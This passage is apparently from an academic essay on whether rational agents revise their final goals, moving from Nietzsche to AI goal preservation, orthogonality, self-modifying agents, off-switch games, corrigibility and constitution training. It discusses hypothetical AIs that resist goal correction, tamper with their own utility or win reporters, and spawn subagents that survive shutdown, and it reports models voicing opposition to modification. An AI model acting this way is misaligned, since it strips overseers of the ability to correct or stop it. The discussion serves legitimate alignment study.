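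*Daybreak* 109 only partly supports the separate-process view. In the passage, the drives determine the outcome and reasoning only serves them, which supports the claim that no independent faculty of reason revises our ends. But the same struggle between drives also determines what a person eats and whether she goes to work. If Nietzsche is right, a change of final ends is an unusually large result of this ordinary process, which counts against the claim that pursuing ends and changing them are two different processes. The notes of 1887 support the separate-process view better, because in them new needs build up first and people judge them differently only afterwards.

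The analogy with a single agent also fails in several ways. People, as Nietzsche describes them, have many drives with no settled ranking instead of a single utility function, so it may not be clear which ends a person had before a change. He also didn't think one set of values suits everybody. He tells the story of Cornaro, an Italian who lived to a great age on very little food and wrote a book recommending his diet to everyone. According to Nietzsche, Cornaro had an unusually slow metabolism, so he became ill whenever he ate more, and his diet would have been bad for most readers. Nietzsche thought moralities are like diets in this respect. He might therefore advise one person to give up compassion as a final end and another to keep it, even if both reasoned equally well.

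The most important difference is that Nietzsche's main examples are changes in a culture rather than in one person's goals. When Rome became Christian, some adults converted, and they are as clear a case as any of people revising their final ends. But many more Romans became Christian because their parents raised them that way, and they had no earlier values to give up. A city can therefore shift from prizing pride to prizing humility in three generations without any citizen changing their mind.

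## Whether a rational machine would keep the goals it was given

Unlike a person, an artificial agent could run indefinitely, and its designers may give it a single utility function instead of many competing drives. Some philosophers and computer scientists have therefore asked whether such an agent would keep its original goal permanently or revise it as it learned more about the world.

### Why an agent would protect its goal

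The usual answer is that it would keep its goal. Stephen Omohundro made the case in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed it. The standard example is an AI whose only final goal is that there should be as many paperclips as possible. Suppose something leads it to consider preserving ecosystems instead. The argument runs like this:

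1. To compare the two goals, the AI needs a standard.
2. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so its standard is still the number of paperclips.
3. If it switched, it would stop trying to make paperclips, and there would probably be fewer of them.
4. So it rejects the new goal.

The AI protects its final goal only as a means to achieving that goal, so it doesn't need to value constancy for its own sake. The argument doesn't cover instrumental goals, which the AI would drop as readily as the man who wanted chocolate gave up on his car keys. Bostrom thinks software may have even more reason to protect its goal than to protect itself, because a program can copy itself or move to another machine, and its goal is served as long as some copy goes on making paperclips.

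Like the regress argument, Omohundro and Bostrom's argument depends on there being no end above a final end. But they are predicting what an agent would do, while the regress argument is about whether anything could justify a final end. Someone who thinks that ecosystems really are worth more than paperclips can still accept their prediction.

### Any goal with any intelligence

An AI that never changes its goal is worrying only if it could have a bad one. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". (Two axes on a graph are orthogonal when they meet at right angles, so a point can move along one without moving along the other.)

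Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning. On this definition the orthogonality thesis is hard to deny, since an agent can search for good plans for any goal, including counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The words "more or less" in the thesis allow for a few exceptions. A very simple mind couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

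The thesis doesn't depend on instrumentalism. Bostrom discusses Parfit's example of a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He takes no side on whether the man is irrational, claiming only that he need not be unintelligent, because he could be extremely good at planning. Similarly, a rationalist about ends can call the paperclip maximiser deeply unreasonable and still expect it to make paperclips very efficiently. Bostrom also doesn't need Hume's view that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act. Even if some moral beliefs can motivate action by themselves, a strong enough desire for paperclips might outweigh them, or a highly intelligent agent might never acquire them.

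The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible. It doesn't imply that designers could easily give an AI whatever goal they liked. Bostrom thinks a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, would be easier to build in than anything resembling human values.

### Three kinds of self-modifying agent

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, put the argument about goal preservation into mathematical form. They found that it holds for only one of the three kinds of agent they defined. In their model, an agent repeatedly acts on the world and observes the result. With each action it also chooses the utility function it will have at the next step, and it can choose to keep the one it has. It values an action like this:

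Value of an action = expected utility of the next step + γ × expected value of everything after that

γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less. The three kinds of agent apply the formula differently:

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its current utility function, and predicts that it will go on acting as it does now, whatever changes it makes to itself.
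- A *realistic* agent also uses its current utility function, but correctly predicts that changing the function will change how it acts.

Suppose an agent will make 100 paperclips if it keeps its goal. If it rewrites its goal, it will make only 5, but the outcome will score 1,000 by the new goal. (These numbers are only for illustration, since utilities in the model run from 0 to 1 at each step.)

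| Agent | Value it puts on keeping the goal | Value it puts on rewriting the goal | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 100 | 1,000 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 100 | 100 | Either |
| Realistic | 100 | 5 | Keeps |

The ignorant agent expects 100 paperclips whether or not it rewrites its goal, because it thinks it will go on making them after the rewrite. It is therefore indifferent between the two options, and could easily rewrite its goal by accident and end up with 5 paperclips.

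Everitt and colleagues prove that a hedonistic agent can do no better than to adopt a utility function that scores every outcome 1. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10, the highest value possible. They imagine a chess-playing AI that enters its moves as text and finds a bug that lets it change its own utility function by entering a command. If it is hedonistic, it sets its utility permanently to the maximum and has no more reason to play well. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to enjoy its meaningless score, and could be hard to stop. A realistic agent would leave its utility function alone, because it would foresee that its later self wouldn't try to win.

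They also prove that a realistic agent that starts out acting optimally will only change itself in ways that leave its behaviour just as good by its original utility function. It might rewrite itself to run faster, for example. So designers don't have to add a penalty for self-modification.

None of this shows that rationality requires an agent to keep its goal. The hedonistic agent also maximises expected utility, but it counts different utilities. Everitt and colleagues say it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well, since performance is measured by the original utility function, which these agents maximise by definition.

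Pettigrew faced the same choice when he asked how much weight a person should give to her future self's values. The hedonistic agent gives them all the weight, and the realistic agent gives them none. If the agent in the example used Pettigrew's weighted average, it would rewrite its goal unless it gave its present values a weight of a little over 0.9, assuming the two scores are on the same scale. Omohundro's argument gives all the weight to present values. It is debatable whether that is right for someone deciding to have a child. In a machine, the weighting depends on how the designers built it, and they may never have considered the question. Everitt and colleagues warn that a system built to maximise its utility at each step, as in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, will have an incentive to modify itself.

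The result about realistic agents assumes that the agent knows which of its actions would modify it. It covers only changes that the agent makes to its own utility function, so a realistic chess player might still tamper with the program that reports who has won. A realistic agent would also resist its designers if they tried to correct a badly chosen goal.

### When changing a goal serves the goal

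Even a realistic agent would change its goal if the change served that goal. Bostrom describes four reasons it might have:

- Others can see its goals, and will deal with it only if it cares about keeping its word.
- Others have preferences about what its goals should be, and it gains by satisfying or frustrating them.
- It has a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate.
- Part of its utility function covers a situation that will almost never arise, and storing that part costs more than it is worth.

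Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, gives a more dramatic case. A more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems kidnaps the paperclip maximiser, reads its code and orders it to adopt the same goal. If the maximiser refuses, the kidnapper will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the maximiser obeys, the kidnapper will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, as big as Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the maximiser rewrites its goal. (The threat might fail against an agent that used functional decision theory, a controversial theory that is partly meant to make agents immune to such blackmail.)

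Like Kate with surgery, the maximiser adopts the new goal to serve an old one but then pursues the new goal for its own sake. Once it has changed goals, it would no longer care if an avalanche buried the heap of paperclips.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) collect many more cases in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). They think an AI would usually change its goal only if it expected the change to advance its current goal, cared how others would treat it, and had a goal that others could at least partly observe.

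Promises are the simplest example. An AI wants Alice's help and promises to reward her. Alice refuses because she knows that once she has helped, rewarding her would only waste the AI's resources. She would help if the AI visibly rewrote its utility function so that it hated breaking promises. In a stranger case, a paperclip maximiser expects to meet enemies who will want to hurt it, so it makes itself hate green paperclips and lets everyone know. The enemies then make green paperclips to spite it, which increases the number of paperclips, as it originally wanted.

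A series of such changes can leave a machine working against its original goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser forms an alliance with a drawing-pin maximiser. To build trust, each rewrites its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and drawing pins. They then meet a more powerful AI whose goal is to make drawing pins and eliminate paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt that goal. By their new standard, the extra drawing pins that the three could make together outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The former paperclip maximiser now has the goal of eliminating paperclips, although each change served the goal it had at the time.

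Miller and colleagues suggest that the AI could protect itself by making its first change on the condition that it would refuse any later change that was worse when judged by its original goal. But its allies would then trust it less, because they would know it still gave paperclips a special status.

How much an AI would change its goals depends on the competition it faces. Miller and colleagues think an AI far more powerful than anyone else would keep its goal, because it wouldn't have to worry about how others treated it. But if many equally advanced AIs competed so fiercely that a slight disadvantage was fatal, and they couldn't agree to limit the competition, each might have to give up almost everything it originally cared about in favour of whatever made the others treat it well. They could all end up with nearly the same utility function. This offers little reassurance about an AI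 with no rivals, which people would also find hardest to stop.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

Many people who worry about advanced AI rely on the orthogonality thesis. The philosophers Müller and Cannon reconstruct their argument as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity, meaning that it could lead to human extinction.

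Müller and Cannon accept each premise on a sympathetic reading, but they think the conclusion doesn't follow because the two readings use "intelligence" in different senses. The premise about losing control concerns general intelligence, the kind people have, at a higher level, while the premise about goals concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching whatever goal one has.

They then look for a single sense of "intelligence" that would make both premises true. If it means general intelligence in both, the premise about goals looks doubtful, because people can ask whether their goals are worth having and sometimes change them, and a far more capable intellect presumably could too.

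If the argument means instrumental intelligence throughout, its premise about losing control looks doubtful. A program can already play Go better than any human, and it endangers nobody because it takes account of nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to take account of things outside the game, such as its power supply. Müller and Cannon describe this as moving to a wider *frame*. An adult playing chess with a child does the same when she remembers that they are supposed to be enjoying themselves, and lets the child win. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine that could consider its power supply would not also consider whether winning matters.

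Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary superintelligence that plays Go. On the standard view, it could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but it couldn't think that some things are more important than winning at Go. They find this limit arbitrary.

### Häggström's replies to the four options

Müller and Cannon list four things that a defender of the standard argument might say about a generally intelligent machine. They reject all four, because people do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. Häggström answers each in turn:

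- *The machine would be unable to reflect on its goals.* Häggström agrees that this is false. A superintelligence, by definition, can do any kind of thinking that people can.
- *It would be able to reflect on them but wouldn't.* He thinks it would reflect on its instrumental goals all the time. How often it would reflect on its final goal is an open question, and the answer may depend on its design.
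- *It would reflect on its goals but never revise them.* He defends a version of this. The machine would judge any new goal by its present one, so it would rarely or never change its final goal except in special situations like the ultimatum.
- *It would revise its goals but not act on the new ones.* He rejects this because an AI's goal, as he uses the word, is whatever the AI acts to achieve.

He also denies that the Go player would be unable to think certain thoughts. It could consider whether killing all humans has negative utility without concluding that it does. A more intelligent agent can likewise consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but is less likely to conclude that it is. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the claim is false when killing all humans leaves the number of wins unchanged. If it means more suffering, or more violations of the Ten Commandments,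 the Go player may well accept the claim and act no differently, because it cares only about winning.

This is a good reply to the charge of arbitrariness, because what motivates the machine could be anything without limiting what the machine can think about.

The replies still need an explanation of why people revise their goals. Häggström suggests that people do so partly because they don't know their final goals, and that a paperclip maximiser is more single-minded because it does know. He says the closest human equivalent may be an addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin. The comparison is awkward, because many addicts wish they didn't want the drug.

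A better explanation may be that people care about many things, which gives them the basis Frankfurt thought they needed for questioning any one of them. The violin student could question winning because she also loved music. The paperclip maximiser cares only about paperclips, so it has no basis for questioning that goal. If this is right, its goal is stable because it has no others, and great intelligence wouldn't change that. But a machine with several conflicting goals might re-rank them much as people do, and the paperclip thought experiment is a poor guide to what it would do.

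### Whether moral knowledge would be enough

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that a machine that switched would have had the goal, from the start, of maximising paperclips only until it found something worthier. Any change of goal can be described this way after the fact, as with Stigler and Becker's deeper goals.

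Häggström later conceded that his answer was somewhat circular. It assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal such as maximising paperclips, which is part of what he was defending. He thinks the assumption would fail if three controversial claims about morality were all true in the right form:

- There are objective moral truths (moral realism).
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them.
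- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them (a strong form of moral internalism).

He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it holds, a superintelligence would probably give up its goal of making paperclips. Häggström is sceptical but doesn't rule it out, so he thinks the possibility lowers the risk from AI without removing it. Even if it holds, the morally right outcome might not be good for humans. If only pleasure matters, a perfectly moral superintelligence might turn human bodies into something that produces more pleasure per kilogram.

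The three claims have respectable support. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey of specialists in metaethics (the study of what morality is). About 65 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. He argues that even if both views are true, they wouldn't make a superintelligence behave well.

Dung's argument starts from the amoralist, someone who understands moral theory and gives excellent moral advice but feels no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists say that anyone who sincerely judges an action to be right must have some motivation to do it. They usually accept that such a person could exist, but deny that he is making a real moral judgement when he calls an action right. They could say the same about a superintelligence that called killing wrong and then turned everyone into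 paperclips, but Dung remarks that this is "not comforting".

Dung's reply works if internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Someone could also make a claim about minds, that no one can fully understand what is bad about suffering without wanting to prevent it. That would be a prediction about how machines would behave, and it would need evidence. Psychopaths, whom Dung mentions as possible real-life amoralists, may count against it, unless their understanding is incomplete.

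### Whether understanding the world would change the goal

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) criticizes the argument for goal preservation without relying on moral truth. He disputes the assumption that an agent's final goal is separate from its understanding of the world. He argues that if an AI's understanding of the world changes, the meaning of its goal will probably change too.

Even a paperclip maximiser has to decide what counts as a paperclip. Suppose it has turned all the paper, and everyone who might have used a paperclip, into more bent pieces of wire. Whether it counts these as paperclips when nobody can ever use them would affect how many it made. A precise technical definition would help only up to a point, because such definitions can depend on scientific theories. The metre, for example, is defined by how far light travels in a vacuum in a given fraction of a second,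 which depends on theories about light and time. If eighteenth-century designers had given a machine a goal concerning phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things released, the machine would later have to decide whether the goal was impossible or whether its designers had really wanted something else.

Bostrom accepts that an agent may have to translate its goal into new terms when it changes its mind about what kinds of things exist. If the original goal didn't settle how to translate it, the machine is only filling a gap, as the violin student may have done when she decided what counted as winning. Totschnig argues more convincingly that designers couldn't predict how the machine would fill the gap. But unpredictability doesn't support his further conclusion that fears of a paperclip maximiser are unfounded, because a machine could reinterpret "paperclip" in many ways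 that would be just as bad for people.

He offers another argument, which he thinks is incontrovertible. A general AI would understand that a goal is "irrelevant and moot" unless some higher value gives it authority. It would therefore adopt only goals it considered valid by the values it recognised.

This assumes that the machine would care whether its goals were valid. Hume's man went on hating pain although he could give no further reason for hating it. A machine whose final goals included having only well-supported goals might give up an unsupported one, as Nietzsche's truthful Christians gave up an unsupported belief. A machine that cared only about paperclips could argue convincingly that its goal had no authority and still keep making them.

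The computer scientist Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, agrees with Totschnig that machines may well change their utility functions, but for more mundane reasons. An agent can be sure of avoiding this only if it can predict every effect of its actions. No agent can, because a perfect model of the world would have to be as complicated as the world. So an agent might change its goal by mistake, by doing something it believed was harmless.

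Dennis also doubts that a real AI would simply maximise a utility function. It might settle for the first action that looks good enough if it has little time, or prefer a safe action to a risky one with a higher expected utility. Some AI systems have goals that they either achieve or don't, such as making *enough* paperclips. A system that chooses in one of these ways might sometimes change its utility function even if keeping it had a higher expected utility.

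These objections dispute the theorem's assumptions about realistic agents, not its proof. They show that an AI's goal could drift, but not in which direction. If the AI can foresee most changes to its goal, it will still have a reason to avoid them, and an agent that knows it makes mistakes may take extra care. Changing a goal by accident is also very different from revising it because one has found a better one.

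### Whether broad abilities bring particular goals

According to Dung, a critic of orthogonality needs to show that an agent must have certain final goals to have or learn certain abilities. He thinks current methods of training AI give some reason to doubt that claim. In reinforcement learning, designers can choose almost any reward, even a pointless one, and the system can become excellent at obtaining it as long as it receives the reward often enough to learn from it. For example, some systems that play video games have become very skilful at scoring points by moving in circles instead of playing the game as intended.

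Dung acknowledges that this evidence applies only if such systems have goals in a relevant sense and the reward determines what those goals are. A superintelligence would also have to solve a wide range of complex problems in the real world, and he leaves open whether a system could learn to do that from just any reward.

The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, has suggested that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations may depend on each other. He points to cognitive deficits in psychopaths, among other evidence. If he is right, a highly intelligent machine would be fairly decent by default. The orthogonality thesis could still be true, because it says only that an intelligent machine with terrible goals is possible, but it would be much less alarming if nobody was likely to build one.

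Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, makes a similar claim about large language models. He traces values to living things' need to keep themselves alive. Language models don't have this need, and they take their goals from their users' prompts, so he thinks they have no drive of their own to survive or dominate. But they learn from text that people wrote, so they pick up human values along with human knowledge. He argues that these values help them focus on what is relevant, and that the orthogonality thesis therefore doesn't apply to them.

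Heylighen argues that an intelligence that kept its values separate would run into the *frame problem*. The real world offers too many combinations of possibilities for any physical computer to evaluate them all, so such an intelligence could never compute a realistic utility function. He takes this to rule out another of Bostrom's claims, that agents with very different final goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation.

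Heylighen may be right that people are more likely to build intelligent machines by training them on human writing than by programming in a utility function. That would make the paperclip maximiser a poor model of the machines they will build. But the argument from computation seems too strong. Chess programs can't evaluate every possible continuation of a game either, yet they still play to win by using approximations. A machine could also learn from human writing what people find relevant without coming to care about it, as a con man learns what matters to his victims. And Dung notes that companies apply reinforcement learning to their language models after the initial training on text, so human writing isn't the only thing that shapes what these models pursue. Experiments can test how they behave when someone tries to change their goals.

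### Which disagreements are about words

We can test whether a disagreement is verbal by imagining that both sides know exactly how a machine works and what situation it is in. If they would predict the same behaviour, they disagree only about how to describe it. Most of these disputes are partly verbal and partly about what machines would do.

| Question | The verbal part | The part about behaviour |
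|---|---|---|
| Does intelligence include reflecting on one's goals? | Whether to use the word for means-end skill alone | Whether a machine that can plan in the wider world would give up its original goal |
| Is a goal change made under threat an exception to orthogonality? | Whether the thesis is about every environment or only some | How often rivals and partners would make such a change worthwhile |
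| Has a machine that reinterprets "paperclip" changed its goal? | Whether the goal is the wording or what the machine does with it | Whether its designers could predict the result |
| Can a machine with a fixed utility function be fully autonomous? | Whether autonomy requires choosing one's own final goal | Whether designers could build in values that last |

Miller and colleagues recognise that the question about threats is partly verbal. They distinguish a strong orthogonality thesis from a weak one. On the strong thesis, nearly any goal can be combined with nearly any level of intelligence in any given environment. On the weak thesis, each such combination is possible in some environment. Their cases count only against the strong thesis. Bostrom wrote that the combinations are possible "in principle", and he listed similar exceptions himself, so he could probably accept most of what they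 say.

The dispute over autonomy is the most purely verbal. Totschnig calls an agent fully autonomous only if it decides for itself what its goal will be. Dennis imagines a machine whose fixed goal is to serve humanity. It makes paperclips until there are enough, then turns to something more useful, and she thinks most people would call it autonomous. Totschnig and Dennis could agree about everything this machine would do and still disagree about whether to call it autonomous. Their practical disagreement is that Totschnig expects a general AI to arrive at its own values, while Dennis thinks designers might be able to supply them.

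Häggström describes the main dispute about behaviour without using most of the contested words. He credits Stuart Armstrong with the idea of treating an AI's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals and asking where such paths could end. If the orthogonality thesis is right, a path could end almost anywhere, and most starting goals would not change. If the Moral Realism Tall Order holds, every path leads to the one goal that morality prescribes. There might also be a moderate number of stable end points, each of which attracts the goals around it. Designers would then have less freedom than Bostrom supposes, and would need to find out which end points were good for people and choose a starting goal that led to one of them. The paths might also never end, in which case an AI would keep changing its goal for as long as it ran.

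## Designing agents whose goals can be revised

Nobody knows where a machine's goals would end up if it could change them freely, but designers have to decide which changes to allow. They can write rules for when an agent drops a goal, leave the agent uncertain about its goal, keep the power to change the goal themselves, or try to build an agent that judges its own final goals. Whichever they choose, they build in an assumption about whether reasoning can revise a final goal.

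### Rules for dropping a goal

*Belief-desire-intention agents* are programs that keep separate track of what they believe, what they want and what they have decided to do. The computer scientists Rao and Georgeff (1995) discuss them as a way to build software for complicated jobs such as managing air traffic. An agent of this kind has to stick to its intentions for a while, because it would never finish anything if it reconsidered its plans at every moment. But it also needs a rule for giving them up. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, describe three:

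- With *blind commitment*, the agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded.
- With *single-minded commitment*, it also drops an intention once it stops believing that success is possible.
- With *open-minded commitment*, it keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded or until what it intends is no longer one of its goals.

Suppose the violin student works like this and intends to win a competition. If she injures her hand beyond repair, she will give up unless her commitment is blind. If she merely stops caring about winning, she will give up only if her commitment is open-minded.

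In the full system, Rao and Georgeff's agents can intend only what they believe is possible, so a blindly committed student could never come to believe that winning was impossible, whatever happened to her hand. Rao and Georgeff add an axiom that every intention must end at some point, and prove that a blindly committed agent will then eventually believe it has succeeded. It will have succeeded only if its beliefs are true.

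Single-minded commitment resembles Nozick's condition about unreachable goals. Every change it allows begins with a change of belief, so an instrumentalist can accept it without admitting that reason judges ends. Open-minded commitment allows more, since the student may stop wanting to win for any reason. But the rule governs only what happens to her plans after she has dropped the goal behind them. The axioms don't explain why she stopped caring about winning or how she came to care about composing. They require her goals to be consistent and, in her view, achievable, which only rules goals out. New ends have to come from outside the system, as we would expect on the separate-process view.

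Rao and Georgeff also describe a mixed agent that is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. It can change its goals, but it won't reconsider a means once it has committed to it. Bertrand Russell's definition of reason suggests the opposite arrangement, in which the ends stay fixed and the agent reconsiders the means. Read strictly, the mixed strategy would let the student keep practising for a competition she no longer wanted to win.

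*Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) also presents a formal theory, an earlier one, of when an agent may drop its goals. It lets designers attach a condition to a goal. For example, a robot could have the goal of fetching coffee until it believes its owner no longer wants any. This works well for instrumental goals, because the designers know what those goals are for. To do the same for a final end, they would have to foresee every good reason for giving it up, including reasons nobody has thought of yet.

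### A machine that is unsure of its goal

The computer scientist Stuart Russell objects to the usual way of building AI, in which designers specify an objective and the machine optimises it. Designers can rarely state an objective precisely enough to avoid unwelcome surprises. As Wright and Sparks (2023) explain in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, he calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then couldn't eat. Russell therefore proposes machines that pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are.

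A machine like this can have a reason to let people switch it off. Stuart Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the argument using a game about an off switch, and a small example is enough to show how it works. Suppose a machine could carry out a plan for its owner. It thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the plan is worth +10 to her and a 0.4 chance that it is worth −20. She knows which. The machine has three choices:

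- If it acts without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- If it shuts down, the value is 0.
- If it proposes the plan and lets her stop it, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Deferring to the owner is best because she will block the plan exactly when it is bad. The machine doesn't need obedience as a goal, since its goal is to satisfy her preferences and she has information that it lacks. But the advantage of deferring shrinks as the machine becomes more certain that she would like the plan.

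| Chance that she would like the plan | Act alone | Shut down | Defer | Advantage of deferring over the next best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

A machine that is certain gains nothing by asking its owner, so even a slight delay would be enough to make it act alone. The owner may also make mistakes. Suppose she gives the wrong answer equally often whether the plan is good or bad. The more confident the machine is in what it knows about her, the lower the error rate above which it should stop deferring to her. That limit is about 43 per cent at a confidence of 0.6, about 18 per cent at 0.9 and about 2 per cent at 0.99.

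This matters more because the machine could become certain of the wrong objective. Its designers have to give it a range of objectives that a person might have, and they could leave out the true one. The machine would then never reach it, however much it learned by the standard rules of probability, so it could settle on the best of the wrong objectives and stop deferring.

It is also doubtful that the machine ever revises its goal. In the expected utility formula, learning about its owner changes the machine's probabilities but not its utility function. One could say that its goal changes from "carry out the plan" to "don't", but both are explained by a deeper goal it had all along, which is to give its owner what she wants. This deeper goal passes the test for redescription because the designers wrote it down in advance. Stuart Russell's design is therefore a cautious form of instrumentalism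 with a single fixed end.

The person being helped can still revise her ends, and the machine must then change how it helps. If it assists the violin student, it will look for competitions when she is seventeen and for manuscript paper when she is twenty. But someone must decide which of her preferences it should serve, which raises Pettigrew's question about how much weight to give a future self. If the machine serves only her present preferences, it might discourage her from trying composition. If it serves whatever she comes to want, it could succeed by teaching her to want something easier to provide.

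### Correction from outside

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent anyone from changing that goal, so designers who get the goal wrong may not be able to correct it. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, describe the problem as whether an agent will cooperate when its designers try to fix a mistake they made in building it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) called this kind of cooperation *corrigibility*.

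Designers could try to make a machine accept correction by adding to its utility whatever it expects to lose by being corrected. Suppose a paperclip maximiser expects to make 100 paperclips if it keeps its goal and 5 if somebody changes it. If its designers add a bonus of 95 whenever they correct it, both outcomes score 100 and it has no reason to resist. The bonus has to be exact, because with 90 the machine would still resist, and with 120 it would have a reason to misbehave so that someone would correct it. Even with the right bonus, it has no reason to preserve its designers' ability to correct it, so it wouldn't give up a single paperclip to repair a broken cable to their control panel.

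A machine may also create *subagents*, such as copies of itself on other computers. Everitt and colleagues point out that these may keep working after people shut down the original, and may create subagents of their own, so a correction would have to reach all of them.

When people correct a machine's goals from outside, they put the separate-process view into practice, because the machine reasons about means while people change its ends. They may have excellent reasons for doing so, but the machine doesn't need to understand them. Its own reasoning could play as little part in the change as a person's does in the effects of a brain injury.

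Developers already change the goals of language models by training them further. Models can express opposition to such changes. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), some models rejected modification more often after researchers trained them on new descriptions of themselves, though the choices were hypothetical.

Some developers train models with a *constitution*, a written set of principles that an AI system uses to judge a model's answers. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) compares this training to reflective equilibrium, a method in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. In this comparison, the model's behaviour stands for its moral principles, each round of criticism and revision makes that behaviour more coherent, and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour test whether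 the equilibrium holds.

The comparison is only partly convincing. Someone looking for reflective equilibrium can give up the principles she started with, as Richardson's deliberator can. But if the constitution stays fixed, any adjustment has to come from the model.

*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes a way to revise the document as well. The process marks each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined, and keeps a record of rejected positions so that people who later reopen a question can see the arguments against the existing answer. The paper tests the process with simulated participants, varying how many act in bad faith and how many committee seats go to developers, whom the simulation assumes to be benign. It acknowledges that the results depend heavily on such assumptions. If the process works, the people who write the constitution will reason together about ends, but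 the model will still receive only the result.

Editing a model's constitution doesn't always change its behaviour much. *Reflect* (2026) describes a method in which a model criticises and revises its answers according to a constitution, and claims that developers can update the values it follows just by editing the text. It also reports that when researchers replaced the principle of harmlessness with one of *harmfulness*, the model's harmlessness rating on 500 prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour fell only from 4.95 to 4.68. The model's tone became more combative and it refused 12 per cent of the requests, but researchers who read its answers found that it hadn't complied with the truly harmful requests.

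Presumably the model's earlier training outweighed the edited text. That is reassuring if the person editing the text is malicious. But edits might be just as ineffective for a developer trying to correct a mistake in that training, so the experiment is evidence against the claim that editing the text is an easy way to update a model's values.

### Machines that respond to reasons

None of these designs requires a machine to judge whether an end is worth having, but Wright and Sparks argue that designers should build machines that can do so. They welcome Stuart Russell's proposal as a step away from treating ends as fixed, but point out that people sometimes want things that aren't good, as Russell himself recognises. A machine that very efficiently gave people something pointless would be intelligent by Russell's definition. Wright and Sparks disagree, because the machine wouldn't be doing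 what there is good reason to do.

Part of this disagreement is about the word "intelligent". But they want a machine that adopts ends in response to reasons, which makes rationalism about ends an engineering aim.

They think their approach also gives uncertainty a more natural role. Uncertainty keeps the machine cooperative in Stuart Russell's design, but they find that role ad hoc and say it isn't clear exactly what kind of uncertainty the machine needs. Suppose the machine in the earlier example becomes certain that its owner wants the plan. Under Russell's design, it has nothing left to ask her. A machine that responds to reasons might still think there was only a 0.6 chance that the plan was worth carrying out, which would give it a reason to wait.

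But the machine would have a reason to wait for someone who knew better, and that person might not be its owner. If it is 90 per cent sure that its plan is good, and thinks its owner misjudges such plans more than about 18 per cent of the time, it should act without her. People could stop the machine only as long as it respected their judgement. A rationalist may accept this if the machine's judgement is better than theirs. But a machine that is confident without having better judgement is dangerous, and its owner might not be able to tell which kind she has.

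Wright and Sparks suggest directions for research, drawing on other fields that have moved away from a purely instrumental idea of rationality, but they don't claim that machines could have the kind of freedom that Kant thought morality requires. Anyone building such a machine would need a way to test whether it was responding to good reasons or only repeating what people call good reasons. The obvious test is to compare its verdicts with human ones, but a machine that learned to pass this test would have learned to predict what people approve of, which brings it back towards Stuart Russell's design.

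### Practices instead of goals

*After Orthogonality*, an essay published in the online magazine The Gradient in February 2026, questions an assumption that the other designs share. It argues that rational people don't direct their actions at final goals, and that rational machines shouldn't either. On its account, rational people take part in *practices*, such as mathematics, friendship or art. A practice includes actions, dispositions, resources and standards for judging the actions, and doing well in it now tends to make it possible to do well later. The essay quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who has observed that good mathematics of one kind tends to lead to good mathematics of other kinds.

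The essay's formula for this is "promote x x-ingly". Someone who cares about honesty in this way promotes honesty honestly, so she won't tell a lie today to prevent two lies tomorrow, whereas an agent that maximised the number of honest statements in the world would.

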